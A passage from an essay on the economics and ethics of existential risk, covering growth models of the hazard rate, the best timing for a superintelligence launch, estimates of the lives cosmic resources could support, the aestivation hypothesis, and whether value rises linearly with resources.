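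By Bostrom's estimate, a gain of that size is worth millions of years of delay, but in this model humanity gets it by going faster. If the model is right, putting safety first is a reason to speed up. Expected growth also helps, because once the planner has started spending on safety, the prospect of a richer future justifies sacrificing more to protect that future.

Survival depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. γ must be above 1 for the planner to reduce the hazard rate fast enough to give humanity any chance of lasting for ever. The simulation uses 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. If the planner valued consumption almost linearly, γ would be close to zero, the hazard rate would settle at a positive level, and catastrophe would be certain.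 People who believe that value is linear in the number of galaxies therefore shouldn't want a government that discounts the future to value consumption linearly too.

Growth also has to be fast enough. With the simulation's parameters, catastrophe is certain if technology grows no faster than the fifth power of time, even if it never stops growing. Exponential growth is fast enough, but it can't continue for millions of years, and a civilisation whose growth levelled off would need some other way to keep reducing its hazard rate.

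### When acceleration raises risk

These results assume that everything relevant to safety speeds up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. Suppose that the hazard rate is A × x, and that x, which now stands for the state of safety policy and tools, improves on a fixed calendar as 1/(1 + t)². Let technology grow as (1 + t)^k. Cumulative risk is then 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1:

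- With k at 0, so that technology stands still, the chance of survival is 37 percent.
- With k at 0.5, it is 14 percent.
- With k at 1 or more, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

In this example each year brings the same improvement in safety however fast technology moves, so slowing down always helps.

*Existential risk and economic growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, raised similar worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The computer scientist Wei Dai had argued that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and gets less effort, so slower growth would leave more time to deal with the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. If they are right, doubling the resources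 for all AI research would bring unsafe AGI much sooner but safe AGI only a little sooner.

Step risk can also reverse the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology is equally risky whether it arrives alone or with others. Speed then doesn't change total risk, because humanity runs the same experiments, only sooner. If ζ is 2, developing the same technologies twice as fast doubles their total risk. Good policy can limit this increase, because running dangerous experiments faster gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety. In the model, acceleration can lower step risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, if society has already begun spending on safety.

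That softening works best when one precaution covers many experiments. Testing wastewater for new viruses protects people from every laboratory in the area, and the cost doesn't rise with the number of laboratories, whereas protective equipment has to be bought for each one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared precautions.

Versions of the paper treat these exceptions differently. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) modelled inventors dividing their effort between ordinary and safety technology, and found that faster growth raises risk at first but improves the odds of survival in the long run. The 2024 version replaced this with a choice about how much consumption to give up for safety. It concluded that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or acceleration itself adds enough danger. The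 2025 version examines which growth rate is safest. According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, balancing state risk against step risk can make that rate finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

The safest speed of progress is above zero, but it could be slower or faster than today's. Suppose that at today's speed the cumulative state risk is 0.05, the cumulative step risk is 0.2, and ζ is 2. At r times today's speed, the total risk is 0.05/r + 0.2 × r, which is lowest when r is one half. Halving the speed would therefore cut the total from 0.25 to 0.2. If the state risk were 0.2 and the step risk 0.1, the safest speed would be about 40 percent faster than today's. We can't tell from the theory alone which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

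If step risk were the only risk, stopping would be safest, because humanity would never run the remaining experiments. The economist Charles Jones found that when new ideas can kill people, safety may eventually outweigh growth so much that the best growth rate falls to zero. But anyone who wants humanity to settle space can't accept a permanent stop, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. They still have to choose how fast to take the steps, and in what order.

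The assumption of good policy is probably the weakest part of the case for speed. The model's planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future, but must respond sensibly to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work arguing that actual policy falls far short of this, even when judged at conventional discount rates. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the risk from AGI depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that shape the balance between speed and safety.

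In the Australian Treasury's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh explained why that balance may be poor. Companies profit from more capable technology, while many of the benefits of defensive technology go to rivals and future generations. He took Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to mean that faster growth could make extinction more or less likely, depending on how it affects society's defences. That is a fair reading, but under their model, people who want to slow all technology down need to point to a policy failure or a step risk large enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also stress that their argument doesn't count against regulating dangerous technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model.

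### Whether the danger is temporary

Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord all suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if people survive it. The astronomical value of safety depends on this being true. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that, across a range of assumptions, reducing risk is less valuable if the level of risk is high, contrary to what most people would expect.

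If every century carries the same extinction risk r, and each century that humanity survives is worth v, the expected value of the future is v × (1 − r)/r. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to v/r, a gain of v. Removing a 20 percent risk this century is therefore worth one century of civilisation, the same as removing a 1 percent risk, because the higher risk also applies to later centuries and so shortens the expected future.

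The estimated value of reducing risk becomes enormous again if we live in a time of perils, when risk is high but will later fall. If this century's risk is 20 percent and later centuries are almost perfectly safe, removing this century's risk adds a fifth of a very long future in expectation. Thorstad objects that people have mostly asserted that the danger will pass, with little argument. Some expect space settlement to provide the protection. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but thinks it has a serious flaw. Aschenbrenner's 2020 model made risk depend on consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, such as the ability to engineer a virus, which a society can keep even if it consumes less.

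Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this criticism. In it, better technology directly raises the hazard rate even if consumption stays the same share of what is possible, and safety spending can still lower it. This answers the objection to the old model's structure. But they assume that β is greater than α, so that spending all the gains from new technology on safety would always be enough to reduce the hazard rate. If β were no greater than α, safety would require consumption to fall towards zero, and growth couldn't save civilisation.

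In a pessimistic case, any competent student could one day build a lethal virus at home, and perhaps no affordable amount of safety spending would be enough. The model shows that a time of perils could have an ordinary economic explanation, but it doesn't establish that we are living through one. On an impersonal view, even a modest chance that the danger is temporary makes safety enormously valuable, so Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who are nearly certain that high risk will continue.

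### How long to wait before a dangerous step

General models of growth don't say when to take a single dangerous step. In 2021, Binder proposed a simple rule for the case of superintelligence. Let h be the annual risk of extinction from everything else, and let q(t) be the chance that a launch in year t goes well. He assumed that a successful launch would end the other dangers. The chance that humanity survives until year t and then launches successfully is

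P(t) = exp(−h × t) × q(t).

Its rate of change has the same sign as q′/q − h, where q′ is the yearly increase in q. Waiting therefore helps as long as the proportional growth rate of the chance of success is greater than h, and the best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

Suppose that the risk of a bad launch is p = 1 − q, and that research reduces it at a constant rate g. The chance of success then rises by g × p a year, so the best time to launch is when

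g × p/(1 − p) = h.

With an initial risk of 20 percent, g at 10 percent a year and h at 0.1 percent, humanity should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent, which takes 30 years. Launching at once would give an 80 percent chance of success. Waiting 30 years would raise that to 96 percent, even after allowing for the other dangers, while waiting a century would give about 90 percent.

The best wait changes surprisingly slowly with h:

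| Annual loss from waiting | Launch risk worth accepting | Best wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 98 years |
| 1 in 5 billion | 0.0000002% | 184 years |

The fourth row uses an upper limit on humanity's natural extinction risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. The first row might apply to a government that fears its own destruction more than humanity's. Such a government would accept a 9 percent risk to everyone, nine times the level that is best for humanity as a whole in the main example. For people who count only those alive today, ordinary mortality also has the same effect as a large h.

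The last row is Ord's estimate of the share of reachable galaxies lost with each year of delay. This loss enters the formula the same way as h, because losing a small share of the galaxies reduces expected value as much as reducing the chance of reaching them by the same share. Adding it to the 0.1 percent risk in the main example makes the best launch date about a minute earlier.

If research made the launch safer much more slowly, with g at 1 percent a year and h at 0.1 percent, the best wait would be 79 years. If g were below 0.4 percent, humanity should launch immediately, because the other dangers would build up faster than the launch got safer. Binder's rule assumes that safety improves with time, much as in the fixed-calendar example, so it favours some delay. If researchers could learn to make superintelligence safe only by building more advanced systems, a pause in development might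 lower g to almost nothing, and waiting would add risk without making the launch much safer.

Even if lost galaxies are the only loss from waiting, the best delay in this example is about 184 years, far shorter than the millions of years in Bostrom's and Ord's estimates. Those estimates are break-even delays, the longest worth accepting for a one-percentage-point gain in safety. After 184 years, the remaining risk is two in a billion, and another year of research would reduce it too little to make up for the galaxies lost that year. With g at 1 percent a year, the best delay would still be only about 1,600 years.

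## How many minds cosmic resources could support, and whether to wait before using them

Break-even delays depend only on shares of the total, so its size doesn't affect them. The size does matter when either speed or safety competes with helping people alive now. The makeup of the total also matters, because some resources run down while people wait and others hardly change.

### What the affectable universe contains

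Ord estimates that the affectable universe holds between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with an average mass about half the Sun's. Counting mass as energy, by E = mc², the whole region contains about 10⁷⁰ joules. Apart from dark energy, which nobody knows how to extract, nearly all of it is matter. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated how much matter probes launched at 99 percent of light speed could reach:

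| Kind of matter | Mass (kg) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark matter | 1.9 × 10⁵² | 85% |
| Gas between galaxies | 3.2 × 10⁵¹ | 14% |
| Stars and their remnants | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ | 0.8% |
| Gas between stars | 6.0 × 10⁴⁹ | 0.3% |
| Black holes | 5.7 × 10⁴⁸ | 0.02% |
| Planets, asteroids and other solid matter | 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.001% |

Physicists have very little idea how to use dark matter, and the gas between galaxies may be too thin to collect. Together they make up about 98 percent of all matter, so including them greatly increases estimates of what a civilisation could use.

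Stars are the most obvious resource, but they convert very little of their mass into light, less than 0.1 percent by Ord's estimate. Matter spiralling into a black hole converts 5.7 percent, over 50 times as much. A civilisation that could feed stars to black holes and collect the light would have little reason to use ordinary starlight.

The image of stars burning to waste exaggerates how much a delay would lose. By Ord's figures, the stars in the affectable universe shine at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or roughly 10⁵⁴ joules a year. If settlers could use only starlight, a year's delay would lose about one part in 10 billion of what the stars can supply. If they could use black holes, it would lose about one part in a trillion. Cosmic expansion removes one part in five billion a year, a larger loss in either case. Nobody has designed a black-hole power station in any detail, but the image is exaggerated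 even if settlers could use only starlight.

### From stars to lives

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended his 2003 estimates from one supercluster to everything that probes could reach. He also counted all the lives that could ever be lived there, instead of the lives lost per second of delay. For biological humans, he reasoned as follows:

- Probes travelling at 99 percent of light speed could reach about 2 × 10²⁰ stars.
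- If a tenth of the stars have a planet that people could live on or make habitable, that gives 2 × 10¹⁹ planets.
- With a billion people on each, 2 × 10²⁸ people could live at once.
- A billion years has room for 10⁷ lifetimes of a century each, so the total is about 10³⁵ lives.

For digital minds, he started from energy:

- Solar collectors around a star like the Sun could capture about 4 × 10²⁶ watts.
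- Very efficient computers could use that power to perform 10⁴⁷ operations per second.
- With 2 × 10²⁰ stars, each shining for about 10¹⁸ seconds, the total is about 10⁸⁵ operations.
- Running a copy of a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁷ for a century of experience. The total is therefore about 10⁵⁸ lives.

Bostrom meant these as lower bounds, and the reading guide's *Superintelligence 8* gives the total as "at least" 10⁸⁵ operations. But the digital estimate assumes that somebody encloses every star. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), humanity has put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit, enough to block roughly 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light.

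In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimated the expected number of future people, whereas Bostrom had estimated how many there could be. Newberry also thought a billion people per star was far too low, since nearly every estimate of Earth's carrying capacity is higher. If Earth can support 11 billion people on the two-billionth of the Sun's energy that reaches it, then habitats using all of the Sun's energy could support about 2 × 10¹⁹. Over 2.5 billion years, that would be roughly 10²⁷ lives in the Solar System alone. Even a one-in-a-million chance of this outcome would give an expected 10²¹ lives.

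Newberry's larger biological estimates contain an arithmetic error. For the Milky Way, he multiplied the Solar System's population by the number of stars, at least 10¹¹, and got 10²⁵ people, but the product is about 10³⁰. After correcting this, his method gives about 10⁵⁰ biological lives for the affectable universe, rather than the 10⁴⁵ or 10⁴⁶ he reported. The error doesn't affect his digital estimates. The table shows the factors behind each total.

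| Estimate | Stars | People per star at once | Centuries | Total lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, biological | 2 × 10²⁰ | 10⁸ | 10⁷ | about 10³⁵ |
| Newberry, biological (corrected) | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | about 10⁵⁰ |
| Newberry, digital | 8 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | about 10⁵⁴ |
| Bostrom, digital | 2 × 10²⁰ | 10²⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ | about 10⁵⁸ |

Estimates that assume humanity stays on Earth are much smaller. Greaves and MacAskill observe in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that humanity has 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species. At Newberry's rate of 11 billion lives per century, that is about 2 × 10¹³ lives. Newberry expected humanity to last a million years on Earth, which gives about 10¹⁴ lives. Nearly all the lives in the astronomical estimates therefore depend on settling space.

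### Which inputs matter most

Travel speed has little effect on the order of magnitude of these totals. Bostrom estimated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, about 30 times fewer than at 99 percent of light speed. That would be a huge loss to anyone who cares about galaxies, but it would only reduce a total of 10⁵⁸ to between 10⁵⁶ and 10⁵⁷.

The computation needed for each brain matters more. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) gives a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* reaches 10¹⁶ by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second, but expresses doubt that 100 operations could faithfully reproduce what a synapse does. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ is more cautious. If 10¹⁴ were enough, his digital total would rise to 10⁶².

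Energy per operation matters even more. Bostrom's 2003 paper assumed 10⁴² operations per second from each star, and *Superintelligence* assumed 100,000 times as many. Newberry avoided the question by assuming that a digital mind needs 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, and that 1 percent of a star's output would go to running minds. The figures in *Superintelligence* imply about four thousandths of a watt per mind. This is the main reason its total is higher than Newberry's, although Newberry assumed more stars and much more time.

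If digital minds wouldn't be conscious, Bostrom's total falls from 10⁵⁸ to 10³⁵. Much of that gap exists because he put his biological people on planets and assumed that nine-tenths of stars would have no people at all. He suggested that rotating habitats like O'Neill's might raise the biological total to 10⁴³. In Newberry's corrected figures, where both kinds of people live on the star's energy, a star supports only about 10,000 times as many digital people as biological ones. Someone who is sure that computers can't be conscious can therefore still believe in an astronomically large future. But that future would be harder to reach if Ord is right that biological humans would find it particularly difficult to survive journeys of millions of years between galaxies.

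Newberry's case for taking digital people seriously rests on surveys in which most AI researchers expected machines eventually to match human abilities. He concedes that a machine could do this without being a person in the moral sense. This is a major concession, because what a machine can do is weak evidence about whether it feels anything. In an expected-value calculation, a 10 percent chance that digital minds are conscious reduces 10⁵⁸ lives only to 10⁵⁷. But 10⁵⁷ is an average, and none of the possible outcomes is close to it. If digital minds feel nothing, galaxies full of them would contain nobody, and on most views the expansion would have failed.

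### The case for waiting until the universe is colder

All the digital estimates assume that settlers start computing when they arrive. They might do far better to wait. The argument starts from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The computer's memory becomes more orderly, so something else has to become more disordered, and normally the computer achieves this by releasing heat. The minimum energy for each erased bit is

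E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in degrees above absolute zero.

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is close to the energy per operation implied by Bostrom's figure of 10⁴⁷ operations per second. The minimum is about 100 times lower at 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of the background radiation that fills space. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* calculates that a computer using the Sun's entire output at that temperature could erase 1.47 × 10⁴⁹ bits per second.

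Computers can avoid most of this energy use through reversible operations, which erase nothing because they keep enough information to be run backwards. But computers still have to erase information to correct errors and reuse memory. A civilisation with a finite supply of energy can therefore do only a finite amount of computing.

The background radiation cools as space expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by faint radiation from the edge of the affectable universe. Each joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now, so the energy in the Earth's mass alone could power more computing than the energy in the whole observable universe could today. They therefore proposed that astronomers see no aliens because advanced civilisations secure their resources early and then lie dormant until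 the universe is cold, an idea they called the aestivation hypothesis.

The full factor of 10³⁰ is out of reach in practice. A computer generates heat, so it would have to run extremely slowly to stay cold. Even a machine the size of a supercluster, running on a single watt, would settle at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin. Near the minimum temperature, the heat from each erasure would take 10¹⁷ years to escape. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature most memory errors come from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't prevent. The universe gets that cold in about 270 billion years. Waiting until then would multiply the number of possible erasures by roughly 300 million, so the ordinary matter in a supercluster could power about 10⁹³ erasures instead of 10⁸⁵.

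### Why a civilisation could start at once

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the resource that limits computing is negentropy, not energy as the aestivation argument assumes. Negentropy measures how far a system is from its most disordered state, and one bit of it erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the universe.

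Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to release disorder into surroundings that have already settled to an even temperature, which can absorb more disorder only if they also receive heat. Matter that hasn't settled can absorb disorder without any extra energy. Suppose two equal blocks start at 400 and 100 kelvin. An engine running on the difference between them can erase bits and put the disorder into the colder block until both reach 250 kelvin. The number of bits it can erase depends on the size of the blocks and their starting temperatures, not on the temperature of outer space. The present universe is full of such temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and cold planets and gas, so a civilisation could start computing now without losing anything.

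Waiting does pay once a civilisation has evened out all the temperature differences within its own matter. It then has to run its engines on the difference between that matter and the background. Bennett and colleagues show that the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

R − 1 − ln R,

where R is the temperature of the matter divided by that of the background. For matter at 300 degrees and a background at 3 degrees, this is about 94. If the civilisation waits until the background has cooled to 0.003 degrees, it is about 100,000, or a thousand times as much. A civilisation that erased as many bits as it could at the start, and then kept taking advantage of every slight cooling, would get hardly anything beyond the first 94.

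Even at that stage, the civilization could continue for a while before it had to wait. It could build a large insulated box, trap some background radiation inside and put disorder into that radiation. Once the outside had cooled further, it could build another box. It would have to release disorder into open space only after it had used all the accessible matter in such ways, so the temperature of open space would not matter until then.

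Sandberg confirmed to the three critics that they had summarised his argument fairly. The 2017 paper had already mentioned that an ordered reservoir could be used for erasure, but supposed that making one would take work unless an untapped one already existed in nature. Bennett and colleagues answer that such reservoirs do exist, on a vast scale. A defender of waiting could still object that no real reservoir is perfectly sealed. Disorder that leaked into the background while it was warm would take more energy to get rid of than if the civilisation had kept it until the background cooled. But a civilisation that waits also suffers losses, since unused stars lose negentropy by shining. The critics seem to be right on the main point.

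Bennett and colleagues' argument removes the reason to stay idle now, but it doesn't rule out a gain from waiting later. In their model, matter that has reached an even temperature still contains its energy as heat, and that heat becomes more useful as the background cools. A civilisation could compute for billions of years, then wait and compute much more. They doubt that this would hold in a more realistic model, because insulation is imperfect, atoms have a finite size and the background radiation thins out. Ord, who cites both papers, treats the gain from waiting as an upper bound, since hardware might never work reliably at such low temperatures.

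In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that computing slowly saves negentropy, because the amount each operation uses is roughly inversely proportional to the time allowed for it. A patient civilisation would therefore run its computers slowly but start them as soon as it could. He also expects it to stay active to watch for attackers.

### Gathering early and spending late

Both sides agree that a civilisation should gather resources early, even if it waits to use them. The civilisations in the 2017 paper expand before going dormant, and the critics conclude that a cooling universe is another reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

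Delaying the gathering of resources by a year loses one part in five billion of the galaxies, whereas delaying their use by a year loses almost nothing if the store is secure, and might bring a small gain. The cosmic background's temperature will halve about every 12 billion years, so even if the aestivation argument were entirely correct, a joule would gain only about one part in 17 billion of its value each year. If the yearly chance of losing the store to accident or theft were higher than that, waiting would do more harm than good. The factor of 10³⁰ comes entirely from compounding this tiny gain for over a trillion years.

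Gathering could also mean moving matter closer together before expansion separates it for good. Centauri Dreams' *A Look at Dark Energy & Long-Term Survival* reports the physicist Dan Hooper's calculation that a civilisation travelling at up to 10 percent of light speed could collect suitable stars from as far away as 160 million light-years, using the stars' own energy to move them. Sandberg and colleagues considered a far more ambitious version, in which settlers spread at nearly the speed of light and send matter home. This could in theory increase the mass of the home supercluster about 2,700 times, but would use up more than 90 percent of everything within reach. If the settlers couldn't use dark matter and thin gas as fuel, they would bring back about a hundredth as much. Gathering matter this way makes sense only for someone who wants the resources in one place. If happy lives are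 equally good anywhere, it is better to leave the matter where it is.

The distinction between gathering resources and spending them favours patience. Gathering requires self-copying machines and probably advanced AI, so rushing to gather resources carries the same dangers as rushing to spend them. But a civilisation that has survived those dangers needn't decide at once what to do with the galaxies. Because light travels faster than any probe, new instructions could catch up with probes already on their way. If the probes held a steady 99 percent of light speed, instructions sent more than 160 million years after their launch would still eventually reach every galaxy they settled. The probes could secure the matter first, while people at home worked out whether digital minds are conscious. That plan depends on machines following new instructions billions of years after they leave, and Ord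 warns that the values of a civilisation this large might drift until something very different had replaced it.

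## Whether more resources keep adding value

Any plan to gather billions of galaxies assumes that a civilisation can keep finding good uses for them. If value levels off instead of rising in proportion to resources, the billionth galaxy might be worth almost nothing.

### Three shapes of value

Let R be the number of galaxies that a civilisation uses well, out of 20 billion within reach. Three simple formulas for their value are:

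- **Linear:** V(R) = R. Every galaxy adds the same amount.
- **Logarithmic:** V(R) = ln(1 + R). Once R is large, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from 10 billion galaxies to 20 billion adds no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000.
- **Bounded:** V(R) = 1 − exp(−R/k). Value approaches a ceiling of 1, and k sets how soon it levels off. With k galaxies a civilisation gets 63 percent of the way to the ceiling, and with 5k galaxies 99 percent.

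The table combines these formulas with Ord's figures for the galaxies lost to cosmic expansion. The middle three columns give shares of the value of everything within reach.

| Shape of value | Lost by a year's delay | Secured by settling only the Local Group | Gained by cutting existential risk by one percentage point | Break-even delay for that cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 360 million | 1% | 50 million years |
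| Logarithmic | 1 in 120 billion | 17% | 1% | 1.3 billion years |
| Bounded, k = 1 trillion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 360 million | 1% | 50 million years |
| Bounded, k = 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 18 million | 1% | 8 billion years |
| Bounded, k = 10 | practically nothing | 99.6% | 1% | no limit |

If value has a low ceiling, the case for rushing to distant galaxies disappears, because the Local Group can supply nearly all the possible value. A catastrophe would lose the Local Group too, so survival matters as much as before.

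A ceiling on value far above anything we could reach makes almost no difference, because value still rises almost linearly with resources within our reach. The logarithmic figures depend heavily on the unit. If R counts stars instead of galaxies, the Milky Way's 10¹¹ stars are worth half as much as all 10²² stars within reach. A utopia around a single star is then worth 1.4 percent of the total, so it is much better than a 0.001 percent chance of everything, whereas a linear view favours taking that chance.

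### Repetition, variety and gambles

The main reason to think value is linear is that a good life doesn't seem to get worse when other people live good lives elsewhere. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, defends the similar principle that the value a period adds to history doesn't depend on how other periods went.

Beckstead uses a pair of cases to test whether value levels off as civilisation grows. In one, the Sun is about to make Earth uninhabitable after a billion years of civilisation, and people can settle one more planet for another billion years. In the other, the same opportunity comes after 100 trillion years of civilisation across much of the galaxy. Settling the planet seems more important in the first case, which suggests that value does level off. But Beckstead suspects that this intuition reflects a bias towards thinking in proportions.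 In one experiment, people preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. He also imagines that the descendants in the second case discover they could flourish for another 10⁸⁰ years. If value had already reached a ceiling, that extra time would be worth practically nothing, which is very hard to believe.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that if value is linear, with each parcel of resources contributing separately, then some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. It might be a whole planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Anyone who finds a universe of identical copies disappointing probably values variety as well as quantity.

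A civilisation could easily avoid exact repetition. Just 200 yes-or-no features allow about 10⁶⁰ different lives, more than the 10⁵⁸ lives in Bostrom's largest estimate. But the differences that matter might run out much sooner. Suppose value is proportional to the number of features a civilisation can explore in every combination. Exploring n features this way takes 2ⁿ lives, so each doubling of the population adds only one feature, and value grows logarithmically with population.

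Bostrom's 2003 argument requires only that some important part of value keep growing with resources. Suppose half the value of the reachable universe is linear in resources and the other half is bounded, with k at 10. A year's delay then loses one part in 10 billion of the total value, and the break-even delay doubles to 100 million years, so this mix strengthens his case for safety over speed.

The best argument for a ceiling on the value of resources comes from gambles. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for reducing the chance of getting them by 0.1 percent. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

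Someone who values years linearly and maximizes expected value would make every trade. Someone who values them logarithmically would stop after about 1,000 trades, with a 37 percent chance of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years. But the devil could tempt that person further by squaring the number of years each time instead. Under expected value theory, only a ceiling on value rules out all such gambles. But near that ceiling, no gain, however large, can justify a tiny extra risk of losing what one has, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

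### When value depends on what exists elsewhere

A ceiling on value would most naturally apply to the universe as a whole, which might contain an enormous number of civilisations we will never meet. The size of the universe has no known upper limit, and *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites an estimate, made with 99 percent confidence, that it is at least 7.7 times as large as the part we can observe.

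Beckstead imagines world leaders who decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mostly to protect future generations. Scientists then discover that happy civilisations fill distant parts of the universe. If the universe's total value has an upper limit and is already close to it, the leaders should conclude that protecting Earth matters far less than they thought. Hardly anyone would accept that, since the asteroid is as dangerous as before and the distant civilisations can't help.

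Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a universe-wide ceiling would make value linear in practice, because humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total and a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. This holds if the curve bends gradually on the scale of the whole universe, but not for every bounded formula. With B galaxies in good use elsewhere, the exponential formula gives the value that R more galaxies add as

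exp(−B/k) × (1 − exp(−R/k)).

However large B is, it shrinks the value of every option by the same factor, so the comparison between speed and safety in the table stays the same. But B does affect how much the whole future matters relative to other concerns. If k is 10 and B is in the billions, the future of humanity is worth almost nothing compared with something like a promise to a friend, unless the importance of the promise shrinks too.

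Average utilitarianism has a similar structure, though it has no fixed ceiling. Adding n people with welfare w to a background population of Z people with average welfare a changes the average by

(w − a) × n/(n + Z).

This levels off once n is much larger than Z. Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1. Raising them all to 2 increases the average by 1, while adding a trillion people at 1.5 increases it by about 0.5, so helping the existing people is better on this view. Now include 10¹⁵ animals with a welfare of 0, which neither choice affects. Helping the existing people then raises the average by only 0.00001, while adding the trillion raises it by about 0.0015, 150 times as much.

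Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many views of this kind behave like additive ones when the background population is large enough. They argue that past animals and possible aliens make the real background population much larger than the present human one. Arguments from the size of the future may therefore work even for people who reject the total view. But the background population can also reverse these arguments. If distant aliens had an average welfare of 3 and greatly outnumbered everyone else, adding people at 1.5 would make things worse by lowering the average.

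We can avoid this dependence by putting the ceiling on the difference humanity makes and ignoring whatever exists elsewhere, but this can lead to strange choices under uncertainty. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. One policy adds 5 either way, so the total is 5 or 15. Another adds 15.1 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4.9 if it is worth 10, so the total is 15.1 or 5.1. The second policy gives better totals at the same odds, but someone with a low enough ceiling on humanity's contribution would choose the first because the contribution it makes is steadier.

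### Suffering near the ceiling

A ceiling on value also makes it harder to weigh good against bad. Suppose the ceiling is 1, a utopia around one star scores 0.5, and suffering follows the same curve with the opposite sign. If we apply the curve to good and bad separately, a civilisation across 10²² stars with one star's worth of suffering scores about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is no better than the single-star utopia, although suffering makes up only one part in 10²² of the larger civilisation.

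If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the curve, a future with a million galaxies of suffering and enough galaxies of happiness to offset them has a value of zero. Adding one small utopia would then take it halfway to the best possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible that such a small change could matter so much.

The choice affects whether to expand at all. Beckstead notes that if good and bad count separately and the good is already near its ceiling, settling another planet has almost no upside but some chance of going terribly. This view implies that expansion should stop, even if the new settlers would almost certainly be happy. If the good has a low ceiling and the bad has none, even survival could be undesirable, because a small chance of vast suffering could outweigh a large chance of the best possible future. The one percent for survival in the table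 therefore depends on leaving out very bad futures.

### Comparing stakes between theories

Someone who is unsure which curve is right could weight each one by their confidence in it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the usual formula for the value of an act, the sum of Cᵢ × Wᵢ over all theories i, where Cᵢ is one's confidence in a theory and Wᵢ is how good the act is if that theory is true. According to the paper, the formula needs a common scale. If one theory's values are in units and another's are in millionths of a unit, the second will have far too much influence on the total.

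Suppose a person is 99 percent confident in the bounded curve with k at 10, and 1 percent confident in linear value. If the reachable universe is worth the same on both views, the linear view barely affects the result, and the break-even delay for a percentage point of safety is roughly 100 billion years. But perhaps the two views should instead agree about the value of the first few stars. The whole reachable universe is then worth two billion times as much on the linear view as on the bounded one. Even at 1 percent confidence, the linear view has about 20 million times as much weight as the bounded view, and the break-even delay falls back to 50 million years.

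Both figures are so long that the choice of scale makes no difference to a delay of a few decades. It matters much more when the theories disagree about what to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

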